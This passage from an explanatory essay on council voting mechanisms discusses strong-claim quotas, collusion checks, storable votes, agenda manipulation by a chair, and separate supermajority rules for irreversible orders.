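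The theorem also covers collusion. With three or more members, the rule also compares members' reports with each other. If A and B each make strong claims on half of the orders, they should both make strong claims on about a quarter of the orders. If their strong claims coincide much more often, the rule replaces the suspicious reports with random ones. With this check, any coalition's gain approaches zero as the number of orders grows.

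The check relies on members having independent preferences. Two doctors on a council might both care strongly about every medical order, and the rule would classify their honest reports as collusion. An AI that could verify what members want might be able to distinguish shared preferences from collusion, but then the council would have less need for quotas.

### When the quotas are wrong

Suppose each council member must make exactly 500 strong claims over the next 1,000 orders. A cares strongly about 800 of the orders and C about only 200. A has to call 300 important orders unimportant, and C has to use its 300 spare claims on orders that don't matter much to it. C will then sometimes defeat A over something C barely cares about.

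Separate quotas of 800 and 200 would fix this, and the theorem allows them. But somebody has to choose them, and every member would like more strong claims. If the AI bases the quotas on past behaviour, members have a reason to act as if they feel strongly about everything during the period it observes. Equal quotas remove that incentive by treating all members as though they felt strongly equally often, which may be the best a council can do when it can't compare their feelings.

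Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes a member's preferences on one order are independent of their preferences on the next. In an epidemic, C might care intensely about fifty medical orders in a row and run out of strong claims before the worst month. Storable votes and voice credits have the same weakness, though they let members decide how many to save for later orders.

### Who decides what comes to a vote

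Anyone who can propose orders can use proposals to run down a colleague's money or votes. Under the pivotal mechanism, A and B could keep proposing an order worth 10 to each of them and disastrous for C. C would have to pay 20 each time to stop it, and A and B would pay nothing. If members spend votes instead of money, C would have fewer left for other orders. Casella suggested that under storable votes, a chair might exhaust opponents' votes before the question the chair cares about most, but she also thought that the freedom to save votes might cancel out this advantage.

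The sequence can also help members guess where the chair will spend the most votes, if they know that the chair likes to settle the most important questions last. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) analyses the sequence of proposals as a message carrying this kind of information when each member has one bonus vote.

A chair can get around quotas by choosing how to divide up questions. Suppose C has 50 strong claims for every 100 orders and cares mainly about one hospital programme. As a single order, the programme takes one strong claim to defend. If the chair splits it into 80 orders, C can't defend them all. The council could take a vote from the proposer of each order that fails, which would discourage these tactics but also some useful proposals.

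### An order that can't be undone

None of these budgets suits a single order of overwhelming importance, because strong claims can't be rationed when there is only one decision. The council can either let every member claim to care strongly, in which case they all will, or forbid such claims altogether.

Putting the order into a long series doesn't help. Suppose a council expects 1,000 routine orders, worth at most 2 each to any member, and one order that decides who will take part in all later votes, worth 10,000. The routine orders are together worth at most 2,000 to a member, so every member should save all their bonus votes for the exceptional order. Members would then have equal votes on every order, and the council would be back to ordinary majority voting. If C hadn't foreseen the exceptional order and had used the saved votes on hospitals, C could win a few small victories but lose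 a permanent place on the council.

Future votes also stop working as payment when a member can win permanent control. That member can promise any number of them, because they will never take place. Requiring something else would bring back the problem of finding anything that such a member would miss.

The council would do better to keep irreversible orders out of the vote budget and decide them under a separate rule, such as requiring nine votes out of ten. It would have to define which orders are irreversible before anyone knew who had saved the most votes, because a member with many saved votes would want to use them on the orders that mattered most.
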